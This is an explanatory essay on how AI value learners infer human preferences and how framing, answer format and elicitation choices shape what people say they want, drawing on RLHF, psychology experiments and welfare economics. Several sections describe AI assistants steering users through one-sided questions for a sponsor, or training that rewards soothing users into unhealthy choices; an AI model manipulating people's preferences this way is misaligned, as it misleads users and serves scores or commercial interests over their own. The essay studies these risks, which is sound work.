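# Constructed preferences and AI: how a system that learns what people want can select which wants it satisfies

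## Value learning and the assumption that preferences already exist

A value learner is an AI system that infers what people want from their answers, ratings or behaviour, and then acts on the inference. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, build such systems because many goals are hard to write down as instructions. Suppose a woman asks one such system, an assistant, to help her decide whether to take a job in another city. If the assistant asks what she would regret losing, she thinks of her friends, her flat and her choir, and says she would rather stay. If it asks what she would enjoy gaining, she thinks of the salary and the sea, and says she would rather go. Both answers are honest and the job is the same, but the assistant will draft a refusal after the first answer and start looking for flats after the second.

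Psychologists would say that a person asked what she wants may be voicing a constructed preference, one she forms while answering, from whatever considerations are salient, instead of recalling it from a stored ranking. Elicitation is any procedure that gets a person to express a preference, including the question, the answer format and the options shown. A frame is a way of presenting a choice that leaves the options unchanged but may change which one the person picks. Pollsters and doctors work with frames too, but a value learner also acts on the answer, and training often scores it on how well it does so. It can therefore have some choice over which of a person's possible preferences it serves, and it can score higher by serving one rather than another.

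### How value learners work

The dominant method for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) developed it on Atari games and simulated robots in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed contractors two video clips of the system's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. Contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer. The researchers then fitted a reward model to these answers. A reward model is a learned estimate of a reward function, which assigns outcomes or actions a number that the system is trained to maximise. Through reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, the system changed its behaviour to score better on the reward model, and the contractors compared clips of the new behaviour. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a backflip.

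With language models, annotators compare written replies instead of clips, and they still do this today. In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic lists "preference selection" among its crowd workers' jobs.

The reward model depends on a formula for how people choose. If r(A) and r(B) are the total rewards of two clips, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

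If A's reward is one point higher than B's, the model predicts that people will pick A 73% of the time. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the recorded answers most probable.

This formula has no term for the question the annotator was asked. Suppose every annotator picks A when the question is framed in terms of gains and B when it is framed in terms of losses, and three quarters of the questions use the gains frame. The fitted model will put A ahead by about 1.1 points, which looks like a fairly solid preference for A. If the proportions were reversed, B would lead by the same margin. The gap would therefore measure how often the questions used each frame. Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes by assuming that one answer in ten is random, but random error doesn't push answers in a consistent direction the way a frame does. Their contractors could also say that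 they were unable to compare two clips, but those answers were left out of the data, so the reward model could not learn when a contractor had no preference to report.

Other value learners infer preferences from behaviour. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system observes what a person does and looks for a reward function that would make those actions sensible. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that the usual model closely resembles the formula above. The probability of an action grows exponentially with its expected value to the person, and an adjustable parameter sets where choices fall between random and perfect. Many recommender systems simply assume that the items people are most likely to click are the ones they find most rewarding.

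A third family of systems, which includes the woman's assistant, learns while it acts. Tiwari (2026), in *GUIDE*, describes a conversational system that chooses each question based on what it has inferred so far, and tests it on simulated investors who need a portfolio. *AssistanceZero* (2025) presents an assistant that helps people build houses in the game Minecraft. It watches the player outline a foundation, infers which of more than 10^400 possible goals the player may have, and starts digging. Some commercial products also work this way. OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025) announced an assistant that asks about budget and desired features, lets the user mark products "Not interested" or "More like this", and then writes a buyer's guide. OpenAI measures its accuracy as the share of recommended products that meet the user's requirements. This measure is sensible,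 but it treats the requirements as given, including any that a clarifying question helped to produce.

These methods all assume that a preference exists before anyone measures it. For Christiano and colleagues, the reward is a "latent factor" that explains the contractors' judgments. In the Minecraft game, the goal exists but is hidden from the assistant. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that RLHF assumes that each annotator has a preference about the reply, that the task captures it, and that averaging over annotators who disagree recovers the true signal. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, reject outright the idea that preferences exist before they are measured, and call elicitation "itself an intervention in preference formation".

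Engineers can use the assumption as a modelling convenience without believing it literally, and it works well for a backflip. Ghafouri and colleagues think that many annotation tasks satisfy it well enough, particularly those where one reply is clearly better than the other. Some direct evidence also suggests that preferences are stable across formats. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), AI agents learned about people's attitudes to risk either from their past choices or from instructions that the people wrote. The agents that saw choices predicted 74% of later choices, and those that read instructions predicted 71%. If choosing and writing called up unrelated preferences, the instructions should have done much worse. But nothing limits the assumption to cases where it holds, because a value learner fits a reward function just as readily when people lack settled preferences as when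 they have them.

### The argument in four steps

The worry about value learners and constructed preferences rests on a short argument.

1. People construct some of their preferences during elicitation.
2. The value learner, or its designer, controls part of the elicitation.
3. Some of the preferences that a person might construct are easier or more profitable to satisfy than others.
4. Optimisation can therefore favour the elicitation that yields those preferences.

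The claim that people construct some of their preferences has the most evidence behind it. Psychologists have shown for decades that wording, answer format and context change what people say they want. Data from AI training also support this claim. Ghafouri and colleagues found that one annotator rated the same neutral reply to the question "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 out of 100 on one occasion and 54 on another. They think the reply can look balanced or evasive, and that the rating depended on which of these came to mind. But if people construct only trivial preferences, the rest of the argument hardly matters.

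Somebody has to choose the questions used to elicit preferences, and often the system does. The algorithm of Christiano and colleagues picked which pairs of clips to send to the contractors. Coding agents also write the options. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic studied why its agent Claude Code stops mid-task and found that 35% of the stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches the agent had proposed, compared with only 13% to clarify a vague or incomplete request.

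Controlling which clips people compare does not by itself introduce bias, though. The algorithm picked pairs on which several versions of the reward model disagreed, because those answers would teach it most. It did not select for a particular answer. The argument applies only if the learner, or its owner, does better under some answers than under others.

Such stakes are easy to find. In the woman's case, the assistant has to write one email if she stays and do weeks of work if she moves, so a system scored on completed requests does better if she stays. An owner that takes a commission on rentals does better if she moves. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives a mathematical treatment of the incentive to make the task easier. It calls a learning process riggable when its expected conclusion about the reward function depends on what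 the learner does. Whether the owner profits from a user's choice depends on its business model. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. That promise protects the user only if it also covers the clarifying questions that come before the answers.

The evidence is thinnest for the remaining step, the inference about what optimisation will do. The claim is only about what can happen, and it holds only if the pressure to score well affects which questions people are asked. A model that learns from comparisons collected in advance has no influence over how people were asked, although its designer did. A model that keeps asking while it acts does have that influence, and there are good reasons to build one. Christiano and colleagues found that gathering comparisons throughout training improved performance and kept the system from exploiting flaws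 in the reward model. Whether real systems then drift towards convenient preferences is an empirical question. The closest evidence comes from simulated recommender systems, chatbots trained on users' approval, and shopping assistants with a sponsor.

### Three routes to a convenient preference

The woman's two conversations are not enough to tell what the assistant did. She may have had no settled view about moving, so that asking about losses produced one preference and asking about gains another. If so, the assistant chose the frame in which she answered.

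But her view may have been settled all along. Suppose she cares most about her friends and a little about money, and a question about gains gave her no occasion to mention friends. Then the assistant left her preferences unchanged but practised selective elicitation, which means choosing questions so that truthful answers favour a particular conclusion.

Or suppose the assistant has asked her about career gains every week for a year, and she has come to care more about her career. She will now say "go" even when a friend asks what she would regret losing. This is an induced preference shift, a change in what a person wants that a system's behaviour causes and that lasts after the question has been asked.

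A transcript can look the same in all three cases, though further questions help somewhat to tell them apart. A woman with a settled view should reach the same answer once the assistant has asked about both gains and losses, whichever it asked about first, while a woman without one may not. Detecting a lasting shift takes time and an estimate of what she would have wanted otherwise.

The routes also differ in what counts as a mistake. Under selective elicitation there is a right answer, and the system can miss it by a measurable amount. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, tested this with simulated shoppers whose preferences stayed fixed. Suppose two pairs of headphones have equal battery life, but the sponsored pair is more comfortable and its rival is better on some other quality. The assistant asks, "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?"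 A shopper who cares most about the rival's strength will truthfully answer "comfort" and get the sponsored pair. Over 40 cases, one-sided questions like this raised the share of sponsored choices from 40% to 70% and lowered the shoppers' average utility by about 0.055 on a scale with a maximum of 1.

No such figure exists for a person who constructs her preference on the spot, because staying and going are equally hers. When a preference changes lastingly, there are two standards, the old preference and the new one, and they may conflict. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a user, Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food. The assistant was trained with rewards for her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about health works better than nagging.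 Alice ends up eating badly and truly satisfied, though her earlier self might have been horrified.

This can happen without anyone planning it, though in Li's test it was planned. The instructions told the questioning model (GPT-6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model) to ask about the sponsor's strength and leave out its rival's. Li also tried a milder instruction, which said only that the platform benefits from one product and that the model should remain helpful. This instruction changed no choices. That is reassuring about current models that are merely told of a commercial interest, but it is little evidence about the effects of training, because nothing in the test rewarded the model over many cases for the sponsor's sales.

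Unintended selection seems most likely to occur during training. If some ways of asking lead to higher scores, reinforcement learning will make them more frequent, whether or not anyone has noticed the connection. Carroll and colleagues argue that common training objectives implicitly reward influence over users in this way, and Armstrong and colleagues remark that a learner may exploit human biases "even accidentally".

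A system's design can select a preference even without optimisation. Christiano and colleagues asked people for comparisons rather than scores, partly because people found comparisons easier in some domains. But Kanwal and Tran note in their review of the psychology that the preferences people express can depend on whether they choose, rate or price the options. When they do, a choice made for convenience determines which preference the system learns, though nobody intends this or profits from it. An auditor could catch a deliberate bias like the one in Li's test by reading the shopping assistant's instructions. A bias from training or the answer format does not appear in those instructions, so the auditor would have to vary the questions and compare people's answers to find it.

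## How wording, answer format and context change what people prefer

Psychologists have spent more than fifty years asking people for the same preference in different ways and comparing the answers. Standard economic theory predicts that a person who has a ranking of her options will report the same ranking however the options are worded and whatever form her answer takes. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, reviewed the first decades of this work and found that both wording and answer format changed the preferences people reported. These effects vary greatly in size, and a few well-known ones have shrunk or disappeared when other researchers repeated the experiments.

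### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, changed only the form of the answer. They showed 173 students pairs of imaginary gambles with about the same expected value (the average amount a person would win per play over many plays). One gamble in each pair was safe, such as a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The other was a long shot, such as a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students first picked which gamble in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the gambles one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell a ticket to play. They had picked the safe gamble about half the time, but 127 of the 173 put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had picked the safe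 one.

The students reported equally strong preferences whether or not they later reversed them, so indifference doesn't explain the reversals. In 42.5% of cases, a student picked the safe gamble but put the higher price on the long shot, and in only 3.1% a student did the reverse. Random slips would have been split far more evenly, so carelessness doesn't explain the pattern either.

Fourteen more students played for real money, with long instructions and reminders of their earlier answers. Eleven of them still reversed at least sometimes. One student, whose interview Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed, preferred the safe gamble three times out of three but eventually priced it at 400 points and the long shot at 550. A person with these preferences is open to a "money pump". The experimenter could sell him the long shot for 550 points, swap it for the safe gamble he prefers, and buy that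 back for 400. He would lose 150 points without playing either bet, and she could repeat the trades. In the interviews, six students changed some answers after a little persuasion, and three more did so after hearing about the money pump. Two refused, insisting that their original answers reflected how they felt about the bets. A value learner designed to correct such inconsistencies would have no grounds for deciding which of those two students' answers to discard.

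In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, the pair reported that gamblers in a Las Vegas casino behaved in much the same way. In one typical pair of bets, 87% of the patrons who chose the safe bet put a higher price on the long shot. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott then set out to discredit the finding. According to Slovic, they listed thirteen objections and possible flaws, including that people might behave oddly around psychologists, and designed their experiments to address them. The reversals still occurred in those experiments.

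Preference reversals also occur outside gambling. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988) asked people about two road safety programmes, one that would hold annual deaths to 500 for $55 million and another that would hold them to 570 for $12 million. When asked to choose, 67% picked the programme that saved more lives. Other people saw the same table with one number missing and filled in a value that would make the programmes equally good. Their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. A government could therefore win support for either programme by choosing the answer format.

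### The disease problem

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) kept the answer format fixed and changed the wording. They asked students to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 Americans. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a programme with a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one, and 72% took the sure programme. A second group of 155 read that 400 people would die under the sure programme, and that the risky one had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% took the sure programme, although saving 200 out of 600 is the same as letting 400 die. Each student saw only one version, so it takes a further calculation to work out how many of them the wording could have swayed.

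Tversky and Kahneman explain the result with prospect theory. People judge an outcome as a gain or loss from some reference point, and each further life gained or lost counts for a little less than the one before. The word "saved" puts the reference point at 600 dead, and "die" puts it at 600 alive. The pair later estimated that people value a gain of x at roughly x^0.88. Leaving aside how people weigh probabilities, the arithmetic is:

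Gains: 200^0.88 ≈ 106, against ⅓ × 600^0.88 ≈ 93

Losses: 400^0.88 ≈ 195, against ⅔ × 600^0.88 ≈ 186

Compared with the gamble, saving 200 people for certain therefore looks better, and losing 400 for certain looks worse. In prospect theory, losses also count about twice as much as gains, but this doesn't affect the choice here because it multiplies the certain loss and the gamble's possible loss equally.

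The effect is real but typically smaller than in the original experiment. Kühberger (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Risky-Choice Framing Effects*, cites an analysis of more than 40 similar studies in which 63% took the sure option under the gain wording and 41% under the loss wording, a gap of 22 percentage points compared with Tversky and Kahneman's 50. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, reproduced the effect with 6,344 people in 36 samples and found that it differed little between laboratory and online participants, or between people in the United States and elsewhere.

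Critics have also questioned whether the two wordings mean the same thing. The psychologist David Mandel suggested that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the sure programme better under the gain wording. The effect seemed to shrink when he added the word "exactly". But Simmons and Nelson (2013), in *"Exactly"*, repeated his procedure with about two and a half times as many people and still found a strong effect. A related objection is that each wording mentions only half the outcome. In one experiment that Kühberger describes, the effect vanished when the sure option gave both the number saved and the number dead. However, *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete* reports a framing effect among 477 people who saw both halves of every option. It is sensible for an AI assistant to state the gains and losses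 of each choice, but it cannot assume that doing so removes the framing effect.

Framing effects vary widely in size. Measured in standard deviations, which describe how spread out people's answers are, the effect in the disease problem is about 0.6. Changing a persuasive message to stress the benefits of acting rather than the harms of not acting makes a difference of about 0.1. One set of studies on food found that positive wording raised people's attitudes by 0.82 but their intentions by only 0.05. If that holds more widely, framing affects a value learner fitted to ratings more than one fitted to what people plan to do. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* pooled 146 experiments and found that framing shifted moral judgments by 0.5 on average, though the estimate shrank after a correction for unpublished null results.

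### Extra options and arbitrary numbers

Adding an option can change people's preference between the existing ones. In *Choice in Context*, Simonson and Tversky (1992) offered people $6 or an elegant pen, and 36% took the pen. When they added a plainly worse pen, hardly anyone chose it, but the elegant pen's share rose to 46%. The worse pen acted as a decoy, making the elegant one look good by comparison. An option can also gain from being in the middle, which is called the compromise effect. In another test, people split evenly between a $170 camera and a $240 camera, but when a $470 model was added, 57% chose the $240 camera and 22% the cheapest.

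The decoy effect has not held up well outside the settings where researchers first studied it. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) found it when people compared options as rows of numbers, but mostly not when they saw pictures or tasted the products. This limits what a shop can do with a decoy on a shelf. Decoys are more of a concern with an AI shopping assistant, which could naturally present its results as a table of specifications.

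What people will pay can also depend on an anchor, a number they have just considered, even when it has nothing to do with the options. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003), students wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price and said whether they would pay it for each of several products. They then stated the most they would pay for each. Students with digits in the top fifth offered about $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered about $16. Yet students in every group offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for the better of two wines, which suggests that they knew how the products compared but not what any of them was worth.

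The size of that effect is in doubt. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) repeated the manipulation and found very weak anchoring for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. Concerns about data have also led journals to retract two other papers that Ariely co-wrote, the second in 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted*. Neither is the anchoring paper. The evidence that an arbitrary number can determine what people want is weaker than the evidence that it can shift factual estimates. Anchors shift those estimates very reliably, and Klein and colleagues found larger effects than the original study when they asked people for quantities such as the height of Mount Everest. But those quantities have right answers, so a biased estimate of them is simply an error.

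### How people build a preference

Slovic thinks people often have no preference until they have to choose, particularly when the choice is important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as one between jobs, homes or surgical treatments. They have no "master list" to consult, so they put a preference together on the spot. Slovic compares these preferences to pitches in an old joke about a baseball umpire, who says "they ain't nothing till I call them". Psychologists have several accounts of how people construct preferences.

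Answer format affects preferences partly because people have to translate what they know into the form the answer requires. A person pricing a gamble starts from the amount she could win, because it is already in dollars, and adjusts it downwards for the odds. She usually adjusts too little, so she puts high prices on long shots. When she chooses between two gambles, she has no such starting number and gives the odds more weight. She may therefore price one gamble higher but choose the other, which is called a preference reversal. If this explanation is right, prizes that aren't in dollars should produce fewer reversals. When researchers replaced cash with prizes such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners, the rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24%. A study that tracked where people looked also found that those who reversed spent more of their time on the payoffs when pricing than when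 choosing.

Choosing between options has its own bias towards whichever attribute seems most important. "It saves more lives" is a good reason to pick a road safety programme, and a person can give it without deciding how much money a life is worth. She has to make that trade-off if she is asked to fill in a missing number instead, such as the cost that would make two programmes equally good.

Payne, Bettman and Johnson describe a person as an "adaptive decision maker" who picks a strategy to suit the task. Someone comparing two flats might weigh rent, size and commute against one another. If she has forty flats to choose from, she is more likely to rule out everything above a certain rent and then everything too far from work. The second strategy takes less effort, but it can eliminate the flat she would have chosen using the first, such as one that is ten pounds over the limit but better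 in every other way. So the number of options and the time allowed can change which flat she chooses, even if she still cares about the same things.

According to query theory, people form preferences by recalling reasons. A person deciding whether to take a job silently asks herself questions in turn, such as "why should I go?" and "why should I stay?" The first question tends to bring up more reasons, because thinking of reasons on one side makes those on the other harder to recall. The balance of reasons decides her preference, so a frame can change it by affecting which question comes first. *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects* (Composto, Duncan and colleagues, 2025) combined findings from 27 papers. Frames changed the order of people's thoughts by about a third of a standard deviation. When experimenters changed the order themselves, the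 effect of the frame on choice fell from 0.92 to 0.39. Because they changed it directly, this is strong evidence that order matters, though a good part of the effect remained. It also suggests that an assistant that asks about both gains and losses may still influence the answer through its choice of which to ask about first.

The political scientist John Zaller gave a similar account of opinion polls. As Ghafouri and colleagues summarise it, people hold a mixture of considerations about a political issue and answer from whichever ones are salient at that moment. Suppose a voter has six considerations in favour of a policy and four against, and answers according to the first that comes to mind. She will say yes 60% of the time. If a news story makes each opposing consideration twice as likely to come to mind as each supporting one, her chance of saying yes drops to 43%, even though she has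 learned nothing and hasn't changed her mind about anything. Some respondents have even less to draw on. Ghafouri and colleagues cite Philip Converse's 1964 finding that many people who were asked the same political question months apart gave effectively random answers. A learner can't tell from a single response whether it has received an answer like that or a constructed preference, which still reflects something the person cares about.

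### When an answer changes later preferences

A person's answer can also affect what she wants afterwards. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people often like an option more after choosing it and like the rejected one less, mostly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. This is hard to measure because a woman who rates two prints equally and then picks one has probably liked it slightly more all along, so her later ratings may favour it even if choosing changed nothing. In *Does choice change preferences*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic avoided this problem by effectively randomising people's first choices between lotteries and paying them according to their decisions. They found no sign that choosing a lottery made people like it more, which suggests that choosing has little effect on preferences about money, even if it affects weak tastes in music or art.

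What people believe they chose may affect their later preferences more than what they actually chose. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographed faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected and asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed the swap at the time on only about 13% of those trials, and many gave reasons for preferring a face they had turned down. Researchers call this choice blindness. In later experiments, people became more likely to pick the face they had wrongly been told they chose, and false feedback about answers to a political questionnaire shifted some attitudes for at least a week. False feedback may therefore change preferences, and an assistant that misremembers what a user said and confidently repeats it back to her could do the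 same by accident.

### The case that people discover their preferences

Plott, whose experiments with Grether had failed to eliminate preference reversals, later proposed a different explanation for them, the "discovered preference hypothesis" (1996). It holds that people respond impulsively to an unfamiliar task at first but, with practice and feedback, come to act on stable and consistent preferences. On this view, experiments mostly observe people before they have worked out what they want. The best evidence comes from experimental markets. Slovic reports that two teams eliminated preference reversals by having people trade repeatedly, see the results and pay heavily for being inconsistent.

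Those markets show that people can learn to be consistent, but not that they had a ranking to discover. Someone who loses money every time she contradicts herself has good reason to stop, and she could do so by adjusting either her prices or her choices. The students in the social security experiment were also largely consistent, even though an arbitrary number had set the level of their prices. A better test would start people from different frames and see whether experience leads them to the same preferences. Ariely and colleagues ran a similar test, asking people how much they would need to be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise. An early mention of a high or low price continued to affect their demands over repeated rounds, even though they had heard the noise. Given the weak replications of their other experiment, this should count only modestly against Plott's view. The larger limitation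 is that few people make most of the choices on Slovic's list, such as moving cities or choosing a cancer treatment, often enough to learn from them.

Itamar Simonson, who helped to discover the compromise effect, has argued that his field overstated the case for constructed preferences. In *Will I Like a "Medium" Pillow?* (2008) he proposes that people also have inherent preferences, which lie dormant until they encounter the thing in question. A person may be disposed to love a kind of device that nobody has invented yet, and will find this out when she first uses one. Experiments on constructed preferences tend to miss such dispositions because they use options that people value almost equally, so small influences can decide the choice. Kühberger's review offers some support for Simonson's view. Describing a product as, say, 80% lean instead of 20% fat matters less, or not at all, once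 people have consumed it.

This correction is fair, and it is consistent with Slovic's version of the thesis, because he never claimed that people construct every preference. Kanwal and Tran likewise treat broad values such as security and benevolence as fairly persistent, though they add that these values influence choices without determining them. The woman with the job offer may have valued both friendship and security all her life, but she has never had to decide how much of one she would give up for the other.

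### Where construction is strongest

People most clearly construct preferences when they face trade-offs, such as lives against dollars or friends against salary, and have no agreed rate of exchange. They don't need to when they can see that one option is better in every respect. Tversky and Kahneman gave 86 people a choice between a 25% chance of winning $240 with a 75% chance of losing $760, and a 25% chance of winning $250 with a 75% chance of losing $750. All 86 took the second gamble, which is better in every respect. But when another group saw the same gambles as two separate decisions, 73% picked the combination that adds up to the worse one.

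These effects are stronger when people are unfamiliar with what they are judging. In an experiment that Slovic describes, people chose between cleaner air and a better computer and also said how much money each was worth to them. They tended to favour the air when choosing and the computer when pricing, and 41% of them reversed their preference. They had some idea of what computers cost but had never bought clean air. Being clever or careful does little to make up for inexperience, since Kühberger finds no consistent link between people's thinking styles and their susceptibility to framing, and only a small one for skill with numbers.

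By these standards, a shopper replacing headphones she has worn for years is unlikely to be swayed much by wording or context. She knows how they feel, and if she chooses badly she will find out within a day. A woman deciding whether to move to a city she has never lived in has to weigh things she has never had to compare, and may not know for years whether she was right. She is also more likely than the shopper to want an assistant's help.

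## Describing choice under different frames, and what stays fixed

The woman with the job offer says she would rather stay when her assistant asks about losses, and rather go when it asks about gains. A standard economic model describes a choice by its options alone, so it treats these two answers as a contradiction. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f): Choice with Frames*, add the frame to the description. They write a choice problem as a pair (A, f), where A is the set of options and f is the frame, and they write c(A, f) for the option the person picks. The woman's answers become:

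c({stay, go}, losses) = stay

c({stay, go}, gains) = go

These are answers to two different problems, so they no longer contradict each other.

Salant and Rubinstein's examples of frames include the order of names on a ballot and a casino table on the front of a holiday catalogue. They contrast these with a matchmaker who picks a man from a set A for a woman f. A different woman makes a different match, so f is not a frame, even though the notation would allow it.

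Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, use a very similar pair and suggest separating its two parts by imagining that somebody else makes the decision on the person's behalf. A red car is still red when somebody else picks it, so colour belongs to the option. The wording of the question the person was asked no longer applies, so it belongs to the frame. A value learner really does act on a person's behalf. If the assistant accepts the job, the woman gets the salary and loses the choir, whichever question it asked.

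How much a learner can infer about tastes depends heavily on whether it records the frame, f. In one of Salant and Rubinstein's examples, a shopper multiplies how much she likes each product by the number of advertisements she has seen for it, and buys the one with the highest score. Suppose she likes tea ten times as much as coffee. If she sees eleven advertisements for coffee and one for tea, she buys coffee. With enough advertising she will buy anything, so an observer who sees which products she has ever bought, but not the advertisements, learns nothing about her tastes. An observer who also counts the advertisements can find the ratio at which she switches, and so work out how much more she likes tea. A reward model with no term for the question has much the same problem as the observer who sees only the purchases.

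### Rankings that hold under every frame

Bernheim and Rangel ask what a planner can conclude about a person's welfare when her choices conflict. They keep only the rankings on which her choices agree. Option x is unambiguously chosen over option y, written x P* y, if she never chooses y when x is available, whatever the frame and whatever else is on offer.

This ranking can never be circular, even if a person's choices are. The student who preferred a safe gamble to a long shot priced the safe one at 400 points and the long shot at 550. If 475 points is a third option, he chooses the safe gamble over the long shot, the long shot over the points, and the points over the safe gamble. Suppose he is offered all three at once and takes the points. He has then chosen the points when the long shot was available, so the long shot is not unambiguously chosen over the points. Whichever option he took,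 one of the three rankings would fail in the same way. A learner that treated only P* as an improvement could not be caught in a money pump.

If the person picks an option from a menu under some frame, P* also ranks no other option on that menu above it. Bernheim and Rangel prove that every other ranking with this property makes fewer distinctions than P*. To get a more complete ranking, a learner would have to treat some of the person's choices as mistakes.

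The drawback of this caution is that P* often leaves options unranked. It doesn't rank whether the woman should stay or go. Suppose a shopper will pay up to $20 for a keyboard after thinking about a low number and up to $50 after thinking about a high one. The shopper buys it at $15 and refuses it at $60 whatever the anchor, but at any price between $20 and $50, P* ranks neither buying nor refusing above the other. Bernheim and Rangel analyze anchoring in general and find that the set of options with nothing ranked above them widens as anchors grow more powerful and shrinks to a single point as their influence disappears. So a learner that ignores frames will be about right where they barely matter.

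The unranked options show how far a value learner can change its conclusion about what a person wants by changing the frame. If an assistant controls the anchor, then at any price between $20 and $50 it can conclude either that she wants the keyboard or that she doesn't. Outside that range, the anchor doesn't change the conclusion.

Latitude also depends on how many frames the learner can use. Adding a frame can remove rankings from P* but never add one, because a ranking must hold under every frame. An assistant that writes its own questions therefore has at least as much latitude as one restricted to a few of them, and probably much more. In the extreme case of the shopper who follows advertising, P* ranks nothing. Bernheim and Rangel accept that if a theory covered every conceivable situation, conflicts might leave choice "essentially useless as a normative guide". They also accept that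 somebody would have to exclude the situations that confuse or manipulate people.

P* does not tell the learner how to use its latitude. In this framework, changing only the frame always has an ambiguous effect on welfare, so an assistant could steer the woman to either answer without making her unambiguously worse off. In *Decisions with Endogenous Frames*, Dalton and Ghosal (2010) criticize both frameworks, arguing that frames matter for welfare in their own right. Salant and Rubinstein, who define a relation close to P*, think it takes a strong assumption to equate what people choose with what is good for them.

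### Consistent choosers and the disease problem

To work out P* for one person, a researcher has to know how that person would choose under every frame, but most data record each person's choices under only one. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show what a researcher can still infer about a group from such data, given four assumptions.

1. The frame doesn't change what a person prefers, only what she chooses.
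2. The frame a person sees is unrelated to how she would choose, as when researchers assign frames at random.
3. A consistent chooser, meaning a person who picks the same option under every frame considered, prefers the option she picks.
4. The frame pushes everyone it affects in the same direction.

In Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, 72% of people chose the sure programme when the outcomes were described as lives saved, and 22% when they were described as deaths. Those who chose it under the "die" wording chose against the frame, so by the fourth assumption they would also have chosen it under the "saved" wording. This means 22% of people would choose the sure programme under either wording. By the same reasoning, the 28% who chose the risky programme under the "saved" wording would choose it under either. For the other 50%, the choice depends on the wording.

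| Group | Share | "Saved" wording | "Die" wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent, prefer the sure programme | 22% | Sure | Sure |
| Consistent, prefer the risky programme | 28% | Risky | Risky |
| Follow the frame | 50% | Sure | Risky |

Among consistent choosers, then, 22 out of every 50 favour the sure programme, or 44%. In general, if a share Y₀ picks an option under the frame that discourages it and Y₁ under the frame that encourages it, the share of consistent choosers who prefer it is

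Y₀ / (Y₀ + 1 − Y₁)

A value learner that uses only the "saved" wording can report 72% support for the sure programme, while one that uses only the "die" wording can report 78% support for the risky one. Both reports count every answer correctly. If the learner mixes the wordings, support for the sure programme is 22% plus half the share of people who see the "saved" wording, so it can produce a majority by showing that wording to more than 56% of people.

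Splitting the wordings evenly gives 47%, not 44%, even though it looks like the fair solution. Half of those who follow the frame end up on each side, which pulls the total towards 50%. Goldin and Reck point out that this could change the result of a referendum that needs a supermajority.

The 44% is much less certain than the arithmetic makes it look. Tversky and Kahneman had only about 150 people in each group, so the margin of error is roughly ten points either way, enough to allow a narrow majority for the sure programme. If some people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", they were comparing different options under the two wordings, and the first assumption fails. The third assumption fails for anyone who makes the same mistake under both wordings. A person who overestimates a one-third chance might choose the risky programme both times, and this would count as her preference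 in the calculation.

The fourth assumption is the hardest to check, because no one is observed under both wordings. Suppose 10% of people defy the frame, choosing the risky programme under the "saved" wording and the sure one under the "die" wording, perhaps because "saved" sounds to them like a sales pitch. To match the observed totals, 12% of people must then consistently choose the sure programme and 18% the risky one, so only 40% of consistent choosers favour the sure programme. If 22% of people defy the frame, no consistent choosers favour it. Without the fourth assumption, the share of consistent choosers who favour the sure programme could be anywhere from 0% to 44%. The share of the whole population that prefers it could be anywhere from 22% to 72% with the assumption, and from 0% to 94% without it.

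The original effect was also unusually large. If we replace 72% and 22% with the figures from later studies that Kühberger cites, 63% and 41%, then 78% of people are consistent choosers and 53% of them favour the sure option, so the majority shifts from the risky option to the sure one. But the learner can still report 63% support for the sure option or 59% for the risky one, depending on which frame it uses.

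None of this shows what the people who follow the frame want, if they want anything. Goldin and Reck try to estimate this using data from a large American firm that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically in 1998. When employees had to opt in, 49.1% joined. When they had to opt out, 85.9% did. So 63.2% would have made the same choice under either default, and 77.7% of these consistent choosers preferred to join. The other 36.8% followed the default. If they had the same preferences as consistent colleagues of similar pay, age, sex and race, 70.9% of them preferred to join. If they followed the default because they had too little at stake to bother choosing, the figure is 56.1%. Enrolment figures alone can't show which assumption is right.

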